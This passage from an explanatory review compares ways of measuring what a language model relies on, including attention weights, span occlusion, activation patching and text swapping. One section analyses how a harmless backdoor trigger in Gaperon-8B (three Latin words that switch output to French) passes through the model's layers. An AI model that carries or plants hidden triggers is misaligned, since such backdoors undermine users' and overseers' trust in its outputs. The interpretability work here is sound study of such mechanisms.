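- In the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, blocking it hardly changed either result.

Since other layers could have supplied the same content, the researchers also ran two cumulative tests. When they blocked the vector from the first layer upwards, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after only the first several layers. When they blocked it from the last layer downwards, accuracy stayed near 40.8% until they reached the early layers. Leaving the early layers unblocked was therefore enough to lower accuracy, but leaving only the late layers unblocked was not. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern. In the list task of Gandikota and colleagues, by contrast, either half of the layers was enough.

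Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the late attention is a symptom of the damage and not its cause. The cumulative tests are good evidence that the attention does not cause the damage. It is less certain that the damage causes the attention, because the vector sits at position 0, where attention sinks usually form, and a token there might attract a large share of the attention whatever it contained.

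One of their controls helps explain the drop in accuracy but not the concentration of attention. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, a random vector in the same place left accuracy almost intact, while the crammed vector reduced it to near zero. The harm therefore comes from what the optimization put into the vector. Comparing the attention on the two vectors would show how much of the concentration also comes from the optimization.

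The result does not necessarily conflict with the serious damage seen when other experiments hide a sink, because the disturbance depends on how much attention mass the mask removes. Removing a mass of 0.60 increases the remaining weights by a factor of 2.5, compared with 20 for a mass of 0.95. HellaSwag accuracy was also already low in the runs that blocked the late layers, which leaves less room for a further fall to show.

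For ordinary prompts, the result is a further reason not to measure attention only in the last layer.

### The most attended message changed nothing

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks requiring a command-line tool that always returned an error. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted one of five messages or none, for a total of 300 runs. They recorded how often the model gave up on the task. On the 36 tasks where all five messages were triggered, they also measured the attention mass on the message from the last 50 generated tokens, in the last layer that uses ordinary attention.

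| Message | Words | Attention mass | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words shuffled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The shuffled message received the most attention, but the model gave up exactly as often with it as with no message. When the same words were in their normal order, they received less attention, but the model gave up more than four times as often.

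The four unshuffled messages have 24, 30, 36 and 42 words, and their attention masses rise in the same order. Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention values to how surprising each message's wording is, but length is a simpler explanation for most of it. Surprise is a reasonable explanation for the one exception, the shuffled message, which gets 28% more attention than the same 36 words in order.

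The study shows that a message can attract attention without changing a particular behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removal, because Santana and Vico did not mask anything. They also measured a decision the model made over many steps, so the shuffled message may well have changed the model's next-token probabilities without changing how often it gave up. Of the model's 32 layers, 24 use linear attention, which passes information along in another way, and the attention measure covers only one of the remaining eight.

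### When attention predicts the effect of removal

Attention agreed with removal only in studies that selected or weighted heads. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, learned coefficients raised the LDS from 0.40 to 0.72. The receiver heads show that selection also matters when it is made without causal data, though the agreement was much weaker. Attention and removal disagreed in studies that averaged over all heads, used a single late layer, or measured tokens that tend to act as sinks.

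The formula for masking in one head explains much of this. It multiplies attention mass by a difference in content, which AT2 never measures. But if the content a head attends to usually matters, a fixed coefficient can stand in for the average difference, and a head that mostly attends to a sink can get a coefficient near zero. This works for typical prompts but fails when a head with a large coefficient attends to a span whose content is useless in that particular case.

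Attention can also predict an effect without causing it. In the shapes task, blocking the final position from attending to the shape's name had almost no effect, because the relay tokens also carried the name. Without that block, heads at the final position could still attend to the name, and their attention would correctly predict that hiding the name from every position does damage. AT2 can exploit this kind of coincidence because it takes its features from the positions that produce the response and its targets from masks that block every path.

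For the same reason, a large coefficient does not show that a head carries the information. Heads often attend to the same places. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, even randomly selected heads had a mean correlation of 0.45 in which sentences they attended to. If two heads attend alike and only one affects the answer, training can assign the large coefficient to either. Determining which head affects the answer requires intervening on the heads.

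### What AT2 inherits from masking

AT2 learns from masked runs, and the LDS and the top-5 drop are also measured by removing sources. Anything that distorts masking will therefore distort the training data and the test in the same way. Good scores show that attention can predict the results of masking, but not that masking measures what the model relied on.

Attention and removal can disagree when a prompt repeats a fact. Suppose that two sentences state the answer and that the most important head gives 0.30 of its attention to the first and 0.05 to the second. AT2 then scores the first about six times as high. But either sentence is enough for the answer, so the two are equally valuable under random masking, and hiding only the first changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that attention weights can represent only the separate effect of each source, not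 the interactions between sources.

The second limitation they name is that AT2 can credit text that supports a word the model didn't write. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention probably goes to text that supports either word. If the response says "cat", AT2 would then give some of the credit to a sentence about dogs, although hiding that sentence might make "cat" more probable.

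The out-of-distribution objection applies strongly to AT2's training, which hides each token independently with probability one half and leaves small gaps throughout the prompt. Scattered hiding was also the more disruptive kind in *What Shared Prefixes Hide*. Some of AT2's coefficients could therefore reflect which heads matter when the text is badly damaged. The transfer to whole sentences is reassuring, but the LDS measurements in the sentence tests also hid about half of the text at once.

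In one experiment, the researchers evaluated the scores by answer quality instead of the probability of the original response. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, where most of the passages are distractors, they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and let the model answer again. The answers improved more than when the researchers chose passages by plain averaging or by a separate fit with 32 masked runs. Attention weighted by head can therefore be used to find passages that help a model answer correctly. The experiment doesn't show that the model relied on the same passages the first time, and for the questions it first got wrong, it may well not have.

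## What activation patching can show that occlusion cannot

A language model should continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Hiding "Colosseum" from the later tokens removes the landmark's identity, the subject of the sentence, and the clue that this subject is a building in Italy. The probability of "Rome" could fall because of any of these losses, or because of the gap that the mask leaves. Activation patching can change the landmark's identity while holding the rest fixed.

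Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with this prompt. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one fact, here "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations, such as the residual-stream vector at every position after every layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. At one place, such as the landmark's position after layer 10, overwrite the activation with the saved one and let the rest of the run continue from there.
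4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat for other places in the model.

Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and ask for a location, so none of these shared features can explain a change in the output. The two landmarks must also have the same number of tokens, or the positions in the two prompts will not line up.

The usual score is the logit difference between the two answers. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 4 in the Colosseum run and −4 in the Louvre run. If the patched run gives −2, the patch moved the difference by 6 of the 8 units between the two runs, or 75%.

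Activation patching lets the experimenter choose what to test by choosing the second prompt, which hiding "Colosseum" does not allow. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model stores the language of the prompt. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the parts of the model that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

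### Following a fact through the layers

Before the first layer, the Colosseum and Louvre runs differ only at the landmark. Patching that position turns one run into the other, so the score is 100%. After the last layer, only the final position's vector affects the prediction, so patching that position has the full effect and patching the landmark has none.

A sweep over the layers in between shows roughly where the fact moves. If patching the landmark stops working around layer 18 and patching the final position starts working at the same depth, the final position probably read the landmark around that layer. If patching some other token works in the middle layers, that token is a relay. A sweep over positions can identify relay tokens, while a final-position knockout can only suggest that they exist.

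Experimenters can also patch smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head. An ordinary patch affects everything computed after it, while path patching restricts the change to one later component. This helps distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual-stream vectors before moving to smaller parts.

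### Noising and denoising

Patching can run in two directions between a clean run, which uses the prompt under study, and a corrupted run, which uses the prompt with the changed fact. Noising, used in the Colosseum example above, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer.

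Heimersheim and Nanda use a three-part circuit to show that these tests can disagree. Components A and B feed component C, which determines the output. In an AND circuit, C works only if both A and B carry the clean information, while in an OR circuit one of them is enough.

| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | Answer lost | No change |
| Noising B alone | Answer lost | No change |
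| Denoising A alone | No change | Answer restored |
| Denoising B alone | No change | Answer restored |

Noising and denoising both find C in both the AND and OR circuits. Noising finds the other two components only in the AND circuit, and denoising finds them only in the OR circuit.

The gap between the two directions has a simple formula. Let $Y(r, c)$ be the output score, where $c$ is 1 if the component's activation comes from the clean run and 0 if it comes from the corrupted one, and $r$ is the same for the rest of the model. Then

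$$\text{noising} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between the component and the rest of the model as the first effect minus the second. If a correct answer scores 1 and a lost answer scores 0, this interaction is +1 for component A in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit.

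Span occlusion is a form of noising. It hides one span of the complete prompt, so a large drop shows that the span was necessary given the rest of the prompt, but not that its content would be enough to produce the answer. Two sentences that state the same fact form an OR circuit, so hiding only one of them can have no effect. Showing the model only one span, as in the comparison with Shapley values, is the closest occlusion comes to denoising.

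A successful denoising patch in a late layer shows where information has arrived, but it reveals little about which earlier parts produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in a later layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

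### A patch can flip a decision that a deletion leaves alone

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching any single component can flip a decision even when deleting any single component does not. In the smallest version of the example, two components each add a number to a score, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one prompt each component adds 1, so the total is 2 and the answer is "yes". On another prompt each adds −0.5, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". Patching either component's value from the first prompt into the second raises the second prompt's total to 0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Deleting either component instead leaves a total of −0.5, so the answer is still "no".

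| Intervention | First component | Second component | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Patch the first from the "yes" prompt | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Delete the first | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The patch moves the total by 1.5, the difference between what the component adds on the two prompts. The deletion moves it by only 0.5, the amount the component was contributing to "no". With other numbers, the deletion could have the larger effect.

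A patch removes support for the old answer and also adds support for the new one, while a deletion only removes support. This difference is a more basic reason for the disagreement than redundancy, which Khemais proposes because the second component still supports "no" after the first has gone. With only one component and a constant of −0.5, the total on the "no" prompt is again −1, a patch raises it to 0.5, and a deletion leaves it at −0.5.

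The theorem assumes a heavily idealised model in which contributions add up, the other components don't react when one is removed, and the decision depends only on the sign of a linear score. In a real transformer, later layers do react. "Deletion" in the theorem also means removing a component's contribution, whereas hiding a span takes text away from many components at once.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. In one of them, patching a single site flipped 85% of decisions, but deleting the corresponding directions from the weights left 57% of answers correct. Across 39 sets of deletions in five networks, the idealised model's predictions got worse as the components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The experiments support the distinction between patching and deletion, but the exact arithmetic does not hold in networks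 whose components interact strongly.

A component can matter because it carries content relevant to the task, or because the rest of the computation degrades without it. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo and Du (2026) compared the effects of replacing and zeroing the same components in two pretrained models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They found an early layer that carried content for factual recall and that standard importance scores had underestimated.

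### Backup components

Some components do little in an ordinary run but take over when another component fails. The best-known case involves prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in writing the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

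An experimenter who saw only the change of 0.28, or 11% of the original difference, might conclude that the three main heads hardly matter. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a typical size for this compensation from *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. If a component normally adds 1 to a logit, later components restore about 0.7 after its removal, so the measured effect is about 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the remaining effect large enough to see in most cases. Dividing every measured effect by 0.3 would still be a mistake, because a figure from one paper may not hold for other models and tasks.

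Noising a main head has the same problem, because a head and its backup behave like an OR circuit. The backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They instead measure the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads in place, and again without them. The candidates whose effect grows most are the likely backups.

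In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. However, the experimenter has to know the main heads first. The success rate also fell to about 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

Span occlusion is less prone to this problem. The backup heads copy the same name as the main heads, so hiding "Mary" from every later token prevents both groups from copying it. The model can still compensate by using other parts of the prompt, such as a second mention of Mary, or facts stored in its weights.

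### What a patching result depends on

Activation patching can reveal only the parts of the model that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. A component that scores zero may therefore still be necessary. Occlusion covers more here because hiding "Angela Merkel" also removes what the two names have in common.

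The choice of prompt pair also affects how well noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both methods. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between the methods was 0.996. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it replaced all the names (0.15 in GPT-2 medium). Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. Narrow pairs therefore give more consistent rankings, but they test fewer of the things the model needs.

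The choice of score can be just as important. In the earlier example, the Louvre run has a logit difference of −4. Suppose a patch from the Colosseum run only damages the model, making "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely. The difference rises to 0, which counts as 50% recovery, although the patch may have carried no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking the two answers separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities and yes/no scores for exploratory work.

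Patching reduces the out-of-distribution problem but doesn't remove it. A patched run combines activations from two prompts, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, summarises a 2025 paper as finding that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, because the patch activates circuits that ordinary inputs never reach. The library flags a result as suspect if the patch has a large effect and the patched activation is far outside the normal range for its component.

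Some experimenters corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of writing a second prompt. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that this method is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than usual, the model could still recover the correct answer.

A full patching sweep needs a separate run for each combination of token and layer, which comes to 3,200 runs for a 100-token prompt and a 32-layer model. Testing 32 heads separately at each place raises the number to 102,400. Occlusion needs one extra run per span. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) kept a search over all token positions manageable by patching the layers of its Llama model in blocks of eight. Gradient approximations are faster still, but they estimate the effects of patches without performing them.

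Patching also requires software that can read and overwrite a model's activations, so it can't be used on models available only through a commercial interface. Occlusion with an attention mask has nearly the same requirement, but occlusion by deleting or replacing text does not.

### Blocking and patching in the same model

Two studies from 2026 used both methods on one model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model with a harmless backdoor. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French. They scored each run by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

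The trigger was blocked by setting its cached keys and values to zero in chosen layers. Unlike a mask, this lets later tokens attend to the trigger's positions, but they get no information from them. Blocking from layer 0 upwards kept the output in English, while blocking only late layers had no effect on the switch to French. So the trigger's information reaches later tokens before the late layers. The experiment does not show where that information goes next or what makes the output French.

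Much of that account comes from patching. The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, then restored the original vector at the final position, one layer at a time. The preference for French returned gradually across layers, rising most steeply around layers 4–5. They concluded that the final position collects information about the trigger over layers 3–7. No single attention head in layers 3–6 restored more than about 3% of the effect, while the feed-forward block in the last layer restored 62%.

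They also patched in the other direction, replacing the final position's vector with one from a run that had ordinary words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers tested. The result for the last layer is unsurprising, because almost nothing can happen after it. The result for layer 5 is more informative, because more than 20 later layers could have read the trigger again but did not restore the French output.

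The location of the early rise is less certain. Patching layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the corruption was noise, but 47% when it was ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise leaves the next few layers with meaningless text to process. In their checks, noise also made the model produce degenerate output, such as repeated characters, in six of ten cases. They say the structure they found does not depend on the type of corruption, but the 47% recovery at layer 3 suggests that much of the trigger may reach the final position earlier than the noise experiments imply.

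Layers 0 and 17 also stood out in the blocking results, and patching only partly explains why. Emptying the trigger positions in layer 0 stops information from passing between the trigger's tokens, so the model may be unable to combine them into words. Patching the attention output of layer 17 restored 22% of the effect on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the researchers call the layer's role unclear.

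*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a small encoder that chooses among options. An encoder has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend to text on both sides. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about payment problems. A marker token in front of each option collects the information that determines that option's score. The researchers moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model's choice followed the name instead of the description. Their fine-tuned version followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

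Blocking the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14–17 of 28 lowered this to 16.2%. With the original names in place, accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers from reading the question, the other options or the text under discussion had little effect. (Attention mass on the names was a reasonable guide to the important layers, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but useless for finding important heads, with a correlation of 0.01 over 448 heads.)

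To patch, the researchers copied vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the moved names. The next table shows how much of the correct option's lead each patch restored, where 1 is complete recovery. The figures cover the two option sets the researchers used to select components. Two other sets gave a similar pattern.

| Vectors restored after layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
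| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Descriptions | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 15, correcting the names repairs most of the damage. By layer 20, correcting them does little, because the markers already hold almost all the information from the names that the decision depends on. Blocking had shown that information must pass from the names to the markers in roughly these layers. Patching also showed that the markers' vectors are then sufficient by themselves.

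Patching can detect only differences between the two runs, and the descriptions have the same wording in both, so the row for the descriptions doesn't mean that the model ignores them. Blocking the markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14–17 raised the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 86.2%, so the descriptions were competing with the names, which patching between these two prompts could not detect.

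Another version of the model, fine-tuned on randomised names, followed the moved name on only 11.2% of questions. Blocking the descriptions in the same layers raised this to 55.9%. The training had left the model's use of names intact but increased the influence of the descriptions enough to outweigh it. All of these questions were synthetic, and the results come from one small architecture.

### Swapping the text of a span

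An experimenter can get some of the benefits of patching without editing activations directly, by replacing the span's text with a matched alternative. In the spare-key prompt, "The spare key is in the drawer" could become "The spare key is in the cupboard". If both versions have the same number of tokens, this is identical to patching the span's embeddings before the first layer.

The experimenter runs both prompts normally and compares the two answers. Let $s$ be the original span, $s'$ its replacement, and $y$ and $y'$ the answers they support. A natural score is

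$$\log \frac{p(y \mid s)}{p(y' \mid s)} - \log \frac{p(y \mid s')}{p(y' \mid s')}$$

Suppose the swap lowers the probability of "Drawer" from 0.90 to 0.01 and raises that of "Cupboard" from 0.002 to 0.88. The score is $6.1 + 4.5 = 10.6$ nats. The rise of "Cupboard" is more useful because it shows that the answer follows the location named in the sentence. Hiding the sentence could show only that "Drawer" becomes less likely.

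In the study of option names, the fine-tuned model answered 86.4% of the full set of 951 questions correctly. Deleting every description lowered this to 83.8%, and replacing every name with a letter lowered it to 85.3%. Either the name or the description is usually enough to identify the right option, so removing only one can make it seem unimportant. When Khan and colleagues put the two in conflict by moving the names to the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name on 58.8% of the questions and the description on 33.1%.

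Swapping part of a prompt leaves ordinary text with no gap, which avoids most of the out-of-distribution problem. The method also works on hybrid models, where an attention mask cannot hide a span completely, and on any commercial model that returns token probabilities. Researchers can also swap instructions, for example by changing "Reply with one word" to "Reply with one sentence" and checking the length of the answer.

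The replacement has to be as plausible as the original. If it puts the spare key in the oven, the model may give the claim less weight because it is strange. A replacement that contradicts a well-known fact competes with what the model learned in training. Trying several replacements shows whether the result depends on one of them. Changing "May" to "June" in the irrelevant sentence about the kitchen gives a baseline for the effect of any small edit.

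Swapping text does not show which layers, heads or relay tokens are involved, and it tests only the detail that the experimenter changed. It also differs from occlusion when the prompt repeats a fact. Changing one of two sentences about the key creates a contradiction, and the answer then depends on which sentence affects the model's output more. This can reveal an influence that hiding either sentence alone would miss, but it measures the model's response to a contradiction that the original prompt did not contain.
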